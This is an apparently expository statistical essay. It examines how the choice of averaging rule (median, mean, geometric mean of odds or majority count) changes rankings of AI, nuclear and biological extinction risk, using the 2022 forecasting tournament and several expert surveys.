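A better model for probabilities assumes that the log-odds follow the bell curve, since odds have no upper limit. This model has no simple formula for the mean, but numerical integration gives 9.4% for the same median and σ, about a tenth of the lognormal figure. The correction is much smaller when the spread is modest. In the worked case with medians of 1% and 2%, it raises the threshold for σ(AI) from 1.55 to about 1.66. The lognormal condition is therefore a fair guide to whether a small difference in spread could reverse a ranking, but the lognormal mean is unreliable when answers span many powers of ten.

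The formula also describes an unlimited population rather than a panel. At σ = 3, half the mean comes from the one person in about 740 with the highest estimate. A panel of 100 has an 87% chance of including no such person, so its mean will usually be well below the theoretical one. If it does include one, its mean may jump. Small panels also cannot show whether the model fits. When Motulsky and colleagues drew samples of ten from a strongly skewed lognormal distribution, nearly half passed statistical tests for a normal distribution.

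The condition fails most seriously when the spread is mainly downward. Suppose five people put AI at 0.0001%, 0.01%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, and all five put nuclear war at 2%. The nuclear median is twice the AI median and σ(nuclear) is zero, so the condition requires a σ(AI) above 1.18 for AI to rank first under the mean. The actual σ(AI) is almost 4, but AI still ranks below nuclear war, with a mean of 0.9% against 2%. The spread comes from the two lowest AI estimates, which are so close to zero that lowering them further would barely change the mean. They do pull AI's geometric mean of odds down to 0.08%. Using a σ computed from all the answers in the formula therefore treats very low estimates, such as one in a million, as evidence that other people gave very high ones, such as 50%.

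A risk with the lower median usually needs some answers well above that median to rank higher by the mean. Low answers can reduce a mean only so far, because at least half the answers are at or above the median, so the mean is never less than half the median. The geometric mean of odds has no such limit, and a few answers close to zero can pull it far below half the median.

### When the median and the geometric mean of odds disagree

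If the log-odds follow a symmetrical curve, their average equals their median, so the geometric mean of odds gives the same result as the median, however wide the curve is. Only the arithmetic mean can then rank the risks differently. The median and the geometric mean of odds can disagree only if the log-odds are skewed, meaning that the answers stretch further on one side of the middle than on the other.

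For each risk, let d be the average log-odds minus the median log-odds. A long tail of very low answers makes d negative. Suppose this time that AI has the higher median, with median odds Q times the nuclear ones. Its average log-odds are then higher than the nuclear average by ln Q + d(AI) − d(nuclear). Nuclear war ranks first under the geometric mean of odds if that sum is negative, so the condition for a reversal is

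d(nuclear) − d(AI) > ln Q.

In the example with the downward spread, d(AI) is about −2.5, which divides the AI odds by nearly 13. If everyone had put nuclear war at 0.5%, AI would have ranked first under the median (1%) and the arithmetic mean (0.9%), but nuclear war would have ranked first under the geometric mean of odds, at six times the AI figure. A much milder skew can change the ranking when the medians are close. In the five-forecaster example, nuclear war's median odds were only 7% above the pandemic's, and it lost first place because skew lowered its geometric mean by 13%.

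The average of any set of numbers lies within one standard deviation of its median, so a reversal is impossible if ln Q is greater than the sum of the two risks' standard deviations of log-odds.

Some statisticians use the geometric mean as a steadier version of the median. Motulsky and colleagues note that if the population is lognormal, a sample's geometric mean is on average a more accurate estimate of the population's median than the sample's median is. With outliers or a different kind of skew, it can be a poor estimate. The discussion under *metaculus and medians* has an extreme example, in which a community gives a 40% chance that unaligned AI kills everyone and a 60% chance that it kills one person. The headline forecast is 9,200 deaths, roughly the geometric mean, while the median is one death and the arithmetic mean is 3.2 billion.

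### Counting who ranks what first

Instead of pooling probabilities, one could ask each person which risk is likelier and count heads. Three forecasters are enough for this to give a different answer:

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 1% | AI |
| Second | 6% | 5% | AI |
| Third | 0.5% | 10% | Nuclear war |
| Median | 2% | 5% | Nuclear war |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.8% | 5.3% | Nuclear war |
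| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 3.7% | Nuclear war |

Two of the three people put AI higher, but nuclear war ranks first under every rule, though the reasons differ. Under the arithmetic mean, the ranking depends on the average difference between each person's two estimates, because that average always equals the difference between the two means. The first two people each put AI one percentage point above nuclear war, and the third puts it 9.5 points below. The average difference is therefore −2.5 points, with the third person's estimates outweighing the other two people's. The geometric mean of odds works the same way with ratios. The AI odds divided by the nuclear odds are 2.02, 1.21 and 0.045 for the three people, and the geometric mean of those ratios is 0.48, which is also the ratio of the pooled odds.

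The mean and the geometric mean of odds can still rank two risks differently, because the mean depends on differences in percentage points and the geometric mean depends on ratios of odds. If one person puts AI at 10% and nuclear war at 5%, and another puts them at 0.01% and 1%, the first person's estimates are further apart in percentage points and the second's are further apart in ratio. AI therefore ranks first under the mean, and nuclear war ranks first under the geometric mean of odds.

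Taking the median of each person's difference between the two risks gives a different result from comparing the two medians. The median of the three differences is +1 point, in favour of AI. With an odd number of people and no ties, the median difference always has the same sign as most people's differences. The two medians, 2% and 5%, come from different people, and nobody in the group gave that pair of estimates.

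The median can rank nuclear war above AI even when almost everyone puts AI higher. Suppose 50 people say 10% for AI and 3% for nuclear war, another 50 say 0.9% and 0.01%, and one person says 1% and 2%. All but one of the 101 put AI higher, yet the medians are 1% for AI and 2% for nuclear war, because the dissenter's answers, only one percentage point apart, fall in the middle of both lists. One dissenter can also reverse the ranking under the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds, but only if the difference between their two answers is large enough to outweigh everyone else's differences combined.

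Election theorists know this problem from Majority Judgement, a voting method devised by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki in which voters grade each candidate and the highest median grade wins. The reasoning about sums in Galton's committees also applies to these grades. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) notes that a majority would reject any grade above the median. A median is therefore the level that a majority vote would choose. The medians for AI and nuclear war are the results of two separate votes on how dangerous each one is, without any vote on which is worse.

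In a simulation in *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017), random samples of voters rated two candidates by how close each stood to them, and one candidate stood at the exact centre of the electorate. Majority rule identified the central candidate more efficiently than choosing the higher median rating did, probably because comparing two ratings from the same voter cancels any tendency to rate both high or both low. Similarly, a forecaster who gives high numbers to every catastrophe adds noise to each median but not to a count of how many forecasters rank AI first. However, the simulation had a best candidate by construction, and a majority of forecasters can be wrong about which risk is greater.

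Counting how many people rank one risk above another also discards information. *The Calculus of Committee Composition* notes that majority rule weights all judges equally, regardless of their confidence or accuracy. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is a thousand times more likely than nuclear war counts the same as someone who thinks it is 1% more likely. The count also doesn't produce a probability that a government could multiply by the number of lives at stake.

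With three or more risks, the majorities may not even form a ranking. Suppose three people give these answers:

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Second | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Third | 2% | 1% | 3% |

Two of the three put AI above nuclear war, two put nuclear war above a pandemic, and two put a pandemic above AI. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) traces such cycles to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 and notes that they can arise whenever there are more than two options. Pooled probabilities cannot form a cycle, because they are numbers on one scale. Here all three risks tie under each rule, at 2% under the mean and median and about 1.8% under the geometric mean of odds.

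## The 2022 tournament under each rule

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI ranks above nuclear war as a cause of human extinction by 2100 under all three rules. The same pool of people answered matching questions about both risks for the same date, so differences in definitions or respondents don't explain the ranking. For some other outcomes and dates, nuclear war ranks first by the superforecasters' medians. The arithmetic mean may well reverse the order in those cases, but the published summaries aren't enough to tell.

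### How the forecasts came about

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Bridget Williams, who wrote up the questions about humanity's longer future, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The experts included 32 AI specialists, 15 people who study long-run risks in general, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

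The process had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams, and each team wrote up the strongest argument for its median forecast and the reasons for higher and lower ones. Superforecasters and experts had been taking part for months by the time they were arguing with each other.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and closer predictions earned higher scores. The institute also awarded prizes for well-argued rationales.

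A good reciprocal score shows that someone can predict what other people think, which may or may not be related to being right about AI. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The best scorers also gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the five AI specialists in the top fifth, it was 0.24%, against 3% for all AI specialists. Counting only the top fifth would therefore lower the median by a factor of about 4 for superforecasters and 12 for AI specialists, without any change in the averaging rule.

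The forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI systems would be able to replace human labour entirely, or would transform the world about as much. Assuming this happened, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%. In the tournament, the same respondents' median for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225%, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the survey question didn't name a cause. Anyone who now thinks the chance of such systems is much higher than 13% has a reason to raise the AI figures, whatever the pooling rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives known outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions,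 but all 38 are short-range.

### Extinction by 2100 under three rules

The Forecasting Research Institute's headline figures are medians. But its *xpt-lib*, a package of data and code, contains the individual forecasts with the names removed, so anyone can apply a different rule to them.

The results below pool superforecasters and experts together and leave out answers of exactly zero. They also turn each person's probability P of extinction by 2100 into a yearly risk, on the assumption that the risk is the same in each of the 78 years from 2023 to 2100:

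yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/78).

| Rule | AI, yearly risk | Nuclear war, yearly risk | AI divided by nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.120% | 0.0208% | 5.8 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00548% | 0.00094% | 5.8 |

AI ranks first under every rule. The arithmetic mean is about 22 times the geometric mean of odds for both AI and nuclear war, so the choice between these two rules barely changes the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk. A factor of 22 could easily change how much a government decides to spend on either risk, however.

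The averaging rule has more effect on AI's apparent share of the total risk. Participants also estimated the probability of extinction from all causes together. The pooled AI estimate is 45% of the pooled all-cause estimate under the median, 40% under the geometric mean of odds and 73% under the arithmetic mean.

These results also depend on who took part. The AI median of 0.0129% a year corresponds to about 1% by 2100, which lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3%. If the institute had recruited twice as many AI specialists, all three pooled AI estimates would probably have been higher.

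It is also odd that using the arithmetic mean instead of the median multiplies the estimate for nuclear war by 16 but the estimate for AI by only 9. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports that participants disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and one would expect the mean to raise the estimate most where disagreement is widest.

### Why the mean favours nuclear war

The lognormal formula, mean = median × exp(σ²/2), goes badly wrong on these answers. In a lognormal distribution the 5th and 95th percentiles are 3.29σ apart on the logarithmic scale. For AI the 95th percentile is about 489,000 times the 5th, so

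σ = ln(489,000) / 3.29 ≈ 3.98, and exp(σ²/2) ≈ 2,800.

The formula therefore predicts an AI mean 2,800 times the median, or about 36% a year, but the actual mean is 0.120%. Assuming instead that the log-odds follow a bell curve lowers the prediction to about 2% a year, which is still 17 times too high. For nuclear war, the 95th percentile is about 5,760 times the 5th, which gives a σ of 2.63 and a predicted mean 32 times the median. The actual ratio is 16, so the formula overestimates it by only a factor of two.

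The trouble is that σ lumps together the spread above the median and the spread below it:

| Yearly risk | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Median divided by 5th percentile | 10,700 | 143 |
| 95th percentile divided by median | 46 | 40 |
| Highest answer divided by median | 247 | 691 |

Between the median and the 95th percentile, the answers for AI and nuclear war are about equally spread out. Nearly all the extra disagreement about AI is among the sceptics, whose answers barely affect an arithmetic mean. If we estimate σ from the upper half alone, the formula predicts a mean 15 times the median for AI and 12 times for nuclear war. These ratios are much closer to the actual 9 and 16, although the formula still wrongly gives AI the larger one.

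The remaining difference comes from the highest answers. Converted back to probabilities by 2100, the highest AI answer was about 92% and the highest nuclear answer about 50%. The AI median was 1%, so no answer could be more than 100 times the median. The nuclear median was 0.1%, and the highest answer was about 500 times that. When a risk's median is low, answers can be a larger multiple of it before they reach 100%, so the mean can be too.

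A single answer can change the mean a lot, even in a group this large. One forecaster's 50% for nuclear war accounts for 28% of the nuclear mean, and another's 92% for AI accounts for 17% of the AI mean. If we remove both answers, the means are still 12 and 8 times the medians, so the gap doesn't depend on these two people.

One person's answer supplies 70% of the mean for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes (the question excluded natural diseases). That answer, the highest given, was again about 50% by 2100. Natural causes rank third behind AI and nuclear war under all three rules, but nuclear war is rated 20 times as likely as natural causes under the median and only 2.5 times as likely under the mean.

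Natural risks are also the only case here with some outside evidence. The long survival of the genus *Homo* implies an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. The forecasters' median, about 1 in 1.6 million a year, and their geometric mean of odds are both below that limit. Their arithmetic mean, about 1 in 12,000, is more than 70 times the limit. For AI, there is no comparable evidence to show whether the extreme answers are wrong.

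### The sceptical end

The sorted lists of answers cross, as they must for the ranking to reverse. The median estimate for AI is ten times the one for nuclear war, but at the 5th percentile the estimate for nuclear war is about seven times the one for AI. So someone who is very sceptical by the group's standards gives nuclear war the higher number.

The crossing is too low down to affect the arithmetic mean, but it does affect the geometric mean of odds, which is 42% of the median for AI and 73% for nuclear war. Moving from the median to the geometric mean of odds therefore lowers the AI estimate relative to the nuclear one by a factor of about 1.7. It would have taken a factor of 10 for AI to rank below nuclear war.

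The order at the 5th percentile also depends on leaving out the zeros. Seven of the 163 AI answers were zero, six of them from superforecasters, and ten of the 161 nuclear answers were zero, eight of them from superforecasters. If we count the zeros, the 5th percentile for nuclear war is zero, because more than 5% of the answers were zero, and the 5th percentile for AI is slightly above zero. AI then ranks above nuclear war again, though that may not mean much.

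These superforecasters probably meant that the risk was too small to be worth a number, since people who forecast for a living or a hobby know how strong a claim zero is. The geometric mean of odds still needs some number in its place:

| Treatment of zeros | AI, yearly risk | Nuclear war, yearly risk | AI divided by nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.0055% | 0.00094% | 5.8 |
| Replace with the 5th percentile of the other answers | 0.0038% | 0.00070% | 5.4 |
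| Replace with the lowest answer above zero | 0.0023% | 0.00026% | 8.9 |
| Keep them | 0 | 0 | tie |

The institute's software for combining forecasts works like the second row, with a percentile the analyst chooses. AI stays ahead unless the analyst keeps the zeros, in which case both estimates are zero and the rule can't rank the two risks. Replacing every zero with the same tiny number can't put nuclear war first, however small the number, because nuclear war has more zeros. Under the arithmetic mean, counting the zeros lowers AI only to 0.115% a year and nuclear war to 0.0195%.

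### Yearly risks and risks to 2100

Averaging yearly risks gives a different answer from averaging the probabilities by 2100 that people wrote down. The choice barely affects the median, because converting between the two keeps people's estimates in the same order. The median probability by 2100 is 1% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear risk, still a tenfold difference.

Converting to yearly risk does distort the arithmetic mean, because it increases the ratio between high and low estimates. A 92% chance by 2100 is 92 times a 1% chance, but the equivalent yearly risk, 3.19%, is 247 times the yearly risk equivalent to 1%. The highest estimates therefore influence a mean of yearly risks even more than a mean of probabilities by 2100.

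We can use the published figures to limit the error. Converting the mean yearly risk back to a risk by 2100 gives 8.9% for AI and 1.6% for nuclear war. Because the conversion to yearly risk stretched the answers, the means of the original answers can't be higher than these figures. The conversion stretched the highest answer most, so we get lower limits by assuming it stretched every answer that much. The means must then be at least 3.5% for AI and 1.2% for nuclear war.

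Even under the assumptions that shrink AI's lead the most, its mean by 2100 is therefore about twice the nuclear mean (3.5% against 1.6%). By similar reasoning, the geometric mean of odds is at least 0.43% for AI and at most 0.11% for nuclear war. AI still ranks first under every rule after the conversion, though its lead under the arithmetic mean could be anywhere from about twofold to about eightfold.

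### When the superforecasters put nuclear war first

The superforecasters' medians at the end of the tournament, from 88 people for each question, show where severity and date change the order:

| Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Higher median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | Nuclear war, 50 times |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | Nuclear war, 2.5 times |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | Nuclear war, 1.9 times |
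| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | Nuclear war, 10 times |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | AI, 3 times |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | AI, 5 times |

Nuclear war leads in four of the six rows, and AI leads in the last two. Hadshar calls AI's lead "roughly an order of magnitude", which overstates factors of three and five. For both kinds of outcome, AI's estimated risk rises relative to that of nuclear war at later dates.

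The teams' written arguments help explain the nuclear numbers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many forecasters started from how often nuclear catastrophes have happened. Most often they counted none, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10% of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change the estimate tenfold or more. Some forecasters instead listed the near misses of the Cold War and guessed how likely each had been to end in war, which meant deciding what counts as a near miss.

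Extinction also depends on nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Forecasters pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and people on remote Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra would not be targets. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

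The 13 nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, twice the superforecasters' figure, and the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear war. If so, estimates of nuclear catastrophe should vary less than estimates of nuclear extinction, which affects whether the mean could rank AI first.

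Biological risks are harder to rank. The tournament didn't ask about extinction or catastrophe from pathogens because the institute's funders worried that discussing these risks might spread dangerous information. A single survey afterwards did ask, but without team discussion. The superforecasters' medians for a catastrophe by 2100 were 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 1% from natural ones. For extinction, they were 0.01% and 0.0018%. The institute adds each pair to get 1.8% and 0.012%, but the sum of two medians may not equal the median for both causes combined.

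On these figures biological risk comes third for both outcomes, but for catastrophe it is close behind AI, at 1.8% against 2.13%. Only 78 of the 88 superforecasters answered the later survey's AI questions, and their tournament median for AI extinction was 0.225%, against 0.38% for all 88. Leaving out the other ten cuts the median by two-fifths. A similar cut to the AI catastrophe median would lower it to about 1.3% and put biological risk second, so the order of those two risks is uncertain even under the median.

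### Extinction by 2030

The best candidate for a real reversal is extinction by 2030, where the superforecasters' median for nuclear war is ten times their median for AI. The institute's summaries give medians but not means. However, the institute also reported a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points for the superforecasters' AI answers, which is 26,000 times the median and gives some information about the mean.

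Let μ be the mean. A probability p is never more than 1, so p² is never more than p, and the average of p² is at most μ. The square of the standard deviation is the average of p² minus μ². Therefore

0.026² ≤ μ − μ² < μ,

and μ is greater than 0.000676, or about 0.07%. The AI mean is at least several hundred times the AI median.

Knowing the size of the group gives a stronger result. When we add up numbers that are zero or more, the total is at least the square root of the sum of their squares. For 88 people this means

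88μ ≥ √(88 × 0.026²), so μ ≥ 0.026/√88 ≈ 0.0028.

The mean is thus at least about 0.28%, or 2,800 times the median. The lowest possible mean would occur if one person had answered about 24% and everyone else zero. An answer that high is plausible, because the highest superforecaster answer in the first stage was 21.9%, which by itself would add 0.25 percentage points to the mean of 88 people.

(Readers of the institute's charts could easily miss it. Their axes stop a little above the 95th percentile of all participants, which is sensible for showing where most answers lie but cuts off exactly the answers that determine the mean.)

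For nuclear war to stay first under the arithmetic mean, its mean would also have to be above 0.28%, or 280 times its median. One superforecaster giving nuclear extinction by 2030 a probability of 25% would be enough. That answer would be strange, since most forecasters thought it would be hard for a nuclear war to kill everybody, but so was the answer of 21.9% for AI. AI probably ranks first under the mean, but the reversal can't be confirmed without the nuclear mean, and it might depend on one person's answer.

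### Other close calls

For a catastrophe by 2100, the median for nuclear war is only 1.9 times the median for AI, close to the twofold lead in the worked lognormal example, so a modest extra spread in the AI answers could reverse the order under the mean. Each superforecaster who moves from near zero to 50% on AI raises the mean of 88 answers by 0.57 percentage points, so four of them would raise it by more than the 1.87 points between the two medians.

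Some evidence suggests that the AI catastrophe answers have the longer upper tail. The AI specialists' median for an AI catastrophe was more than five times the superforecasters' median, while the nuclear specialists' median for a nuclear catastrophe was only twice the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates, but not for near ones. However, forecasters were similarly thought to disagree widely about AI extinction, and there the mean favoured nuclear war. Differences between groups are also weak evidence of the spread among the superforecasters.

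For extinction by 2050, AI leads nuclear war under the median, by 0.03% to 0.01%, but a long tail of tiny AI answers might put nuclear war first under the geometric mean of odds. AI's estimate would have to fall by a factor of three relative to nuclear war's between the median and the geometric mean. In the pooled answers on extinction by 2100, it fell by a factor of 1.7. The superforecasters' AI answers were more spread out for 2030 than for 2100, so the tail for 2050 may also be longer than the tail for 2100, and a factor of three seems possible. The way the analyst treats answers of zero could decide which risk ranks first.

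The data needed to check this are public. The Forecasting Research Institute labels which anonymous forecasters were superforecasters and gives the stage of each forecast, so the missing means can be calculated quickly. The results may differ slightly from the original report, partly because programs store very large numbers differently. Until someone reports those means for both risks, the tournament firmly shows the same order under each rule only for extinction by 2100 among all participants, and the rule might change the order in several other comparisons.

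### Where they would spend the money

Both before and after the tournament, participants also said how they would separately divide an extra $10,000, 100 new researchers and $50 billion among the risks. For the $50 billion, they had to imagine a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

Superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share on every question, with one exception. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. This ranking matches their medians for catastrophe but not for extinction by 2100.

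The same people put nuclear war first when dividing a whole budget but AI first when adding to existing efforts. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded relative to nuclear risk, and so a better use of the next dollar, even though they thought nuclear risk should get more in total.

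## Rankings assembled from separate surveys

Few panels have answered matching questions about AI, nuclear war and pandemics, so people who want a ranking often combine results from separate surveys. They take the AI figure from a survey of AI researchers, the nuclear figure from nuclear specialists and the biological figure from a third source. Each research team chose its own way to summarise the answers. If one published a mean and another a median, AI can rank first only because the list mixes two kinds of average.

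### One survey, several headline numbers

The AI figure usually comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. Different random groups saw different wordings:

| What respondents estimated | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
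| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the long-run result is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

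The often-quoted mean of 14.4% belongs to the version with a 100-year limit, where it is 2.9 times the median.

The wording of the question also affects the estimates. Extinction through losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general, because it is one form of it, but the people asked about control gave a median twice as high. The "extremely bad" question had respondents divide 100% among several kinds of outcome, good and bad, and its mean was little more than half the first question's.

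The median can also stay the same when the mean changes. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, probably because many people choose that round number, so the other answers can change a good deal before the median does.

Newer results from the same series have been slow to arrive. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for more recent results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still used the 2023 survey as its benchmark, quoting both the survey's median and its mean.

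Many writers quote only the mean or only the median. AlexChalk's question mentions the median of about 5%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives only the mean of 14.4%. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, lists averages of 14% to 19.4% for AI researchers but medians of 20% and 30% for AI safety researchers. A reader of that list could easily think the two groups nearly agree. The medians are 5% or 10% for the AI researchers and 20% or 30% for the safety researchers, although the questions also differed.

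### Adding the nuclear and biological figures

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists on nuclear war. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median was 5% among 110 experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the American public.

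They chose the median because it is simple, transparent and resistant to outliers, and because in their earlier work it had never given the highest or lowest result among the rules they tried. But they used means when they asked people to divide 100% among possible theatres of war, so that the shares would add up to 100%.

Williams and colleagues also list older nuclear surveys, including a 2015 poll of 50 national security experts about a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War. They give that poll's median as 5% in the text but 6.8% in their table of medians. One of the two may be a mean, which would show how easily figures get mislabelled when they are copied from one report to another.

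For biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median probability for 2028 was 0.3%.

A list made from these three surveys would contain the following:

| Risk | Event | Period | Reported summary |
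|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Nuclear war | More than 10 million deaths within five years | To 2045 | Median 5% |
| Biological | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | Median 0.3% |

With medians throughout, AI and nuclear war tie at 5%. Replacing only AI's median with its mean puts AI first, at nearly three times the nuclear figure. But the mean of the nuclear answers must also be well above 5%.

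The published spread shows roughly where that mean lies. A quarter of the nuclear experts answered 1% or less, a quarter between 1% and 5%, a quarter between 5% and 18.5%, and a quarter 18.5% or more. Even if everyone gave the lowest answer possible in their quarter, the mean would be

(0 + 1 + 5 + 18.5) / 4 = 6.1%.

But answers that low would be too close together to produce the standard deviation of 18.4 percentage points. The lowest mean consistent with that spread is almost 9%, which would require about four of the 110 experts to say 100%. The highest is about 18%, which would require everyone in the top quarter to say about 48% and everyone else to give the highest answer possible in their quarter.

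The nuclear mean is therefore between 9% and 18%, and AI's mean of 14.4% falls inside that range, so either risk could rank first when their means are compared. AI's threefold lead came from comparing its mean with the nuclear median.

The choice of survey question and of whom to survey matters as much as the choice of average. If the list uses the question about losing control of AI, AI leads by the median (10% against 5%) and by the mean (19.4% against 18% at most). AI also ranks first if the list uses the superforecasters' nuclear median of 1%, but if it uses the public's 10%, nuclear war ranks ahead of AI's usual 5%.

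### Why the figures can't be compared anyway

The periods in the table run from one year to a hundred. If we assume that yearly risk stays constant, we can convert all three estimates to a century. A 5% risk over about 20 years becomes 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and a yearly risk of 0.3% becomes 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 26%. Biological risk then ranks first, nuclear war second and AI last, whether we use AI's median or its mean.

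The 26% isn't credible, though, because the biological experts expected the risk to change as AI improved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate rose to 1.5% a year if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect that before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. At 1.5% a year, the risk over a century would be 78%.

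Differences in severity make the surveys harder to compare than differences in time period do. Ten million deaths is about one person in 800, and 100,000 deaths is one in 80,000. The AI question asks about the end of humanity or its permanent loss of power, and a loss of power might not kill anyone. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that nuclear war would cause extinction by 2100 was 54 times lower than their median for it killing a tenth of humanity. A correction close to that size would put nuclear war far below AI under every averaging rule. AI therefore ranks last once the periods match but probably first once the severity matches, and the threefold difference between its mean and median is small by comparison.

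Some definitions of catastrophe are looser still. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 AI risks and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The University of Queensland (2026) explains that "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. An AI failure could therefore count without killing anyone, so these estimates are not directly comparable with the 5% for nuclear war by 2045.

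Two surveys of the same hazard can give estimates that would make little sense as one person's beliefs. In 2022, superforecasters gave a median of 1.83% for a nuclear war that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. In 2024, superforecasters gave 1% for one that kills more than 10 million people by 2045. A war that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, also kills 10 million, so the 2024 figure should be much higher unless nearly all the danger lies between 2045 and 2050. Surveying different people two years apart was enough to reverse the order, so a twofold gap between an AI survey and a nuclear survey is weak evidence about which hazard ranks higher.

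The categories can also overlap. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the resulting epidemic would count in the biological survey, and an AI researcher might reasonably count it as an AI catastrophe too.

### The older collections

Before these surveys existed, people who compared risks often relied on an informal poll taken at a 2008 conference in Oxford. Aird (2020) records its medians in a database of published estimates. For human extinction by 2100, they were 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear wars and 19% for all causes together. The same group estimated the same outcome by the same date for each risk, which makes this a better comparison than most later ones. The headline results were only medians, so they can't be used to check whether AI and nanotechnology would still tie under another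 averaging rule.

Metaculus had a series called Ragnarök, which asked what would turn out to be the cause if a catastrophe killed at least a tenth of humanity. One set of its community forecasts gave AI 34%, nuclear war 30%, bioengineered organisms 27% and natural pandemics 11%. With climate change, nanotechnology and other causes included, the total was 132%. Rescaling everything to 100% leaves AI first. But if we add the two kinds of biological risk together, as many rankings do, biology gets 38% and overtakes AI. (These community forecasts were medians, and adding medians is only a rough guide.)

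Metaculus also had a question on whether any humans would be alive in 2100. Aird records that in July 2019 the median probability of extinction was 1% and the mean was 8%. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives a Metaculus mean of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, as of March 2026, with about 3 percentage points due to AI. Comparing the two means suggests that the estimated risk fell from 8% to 5%, even though the newer figure includes near-extinction. Comparing the 2019 median with the 2026 mean would suggest a fivefold rise.

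Aird warns that most of the estimates in each category describe slightly different things, and that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, a set of slides on the same problem, lists common errors, including mixing time horizons, mixing severities and using only the arithmetic mean.

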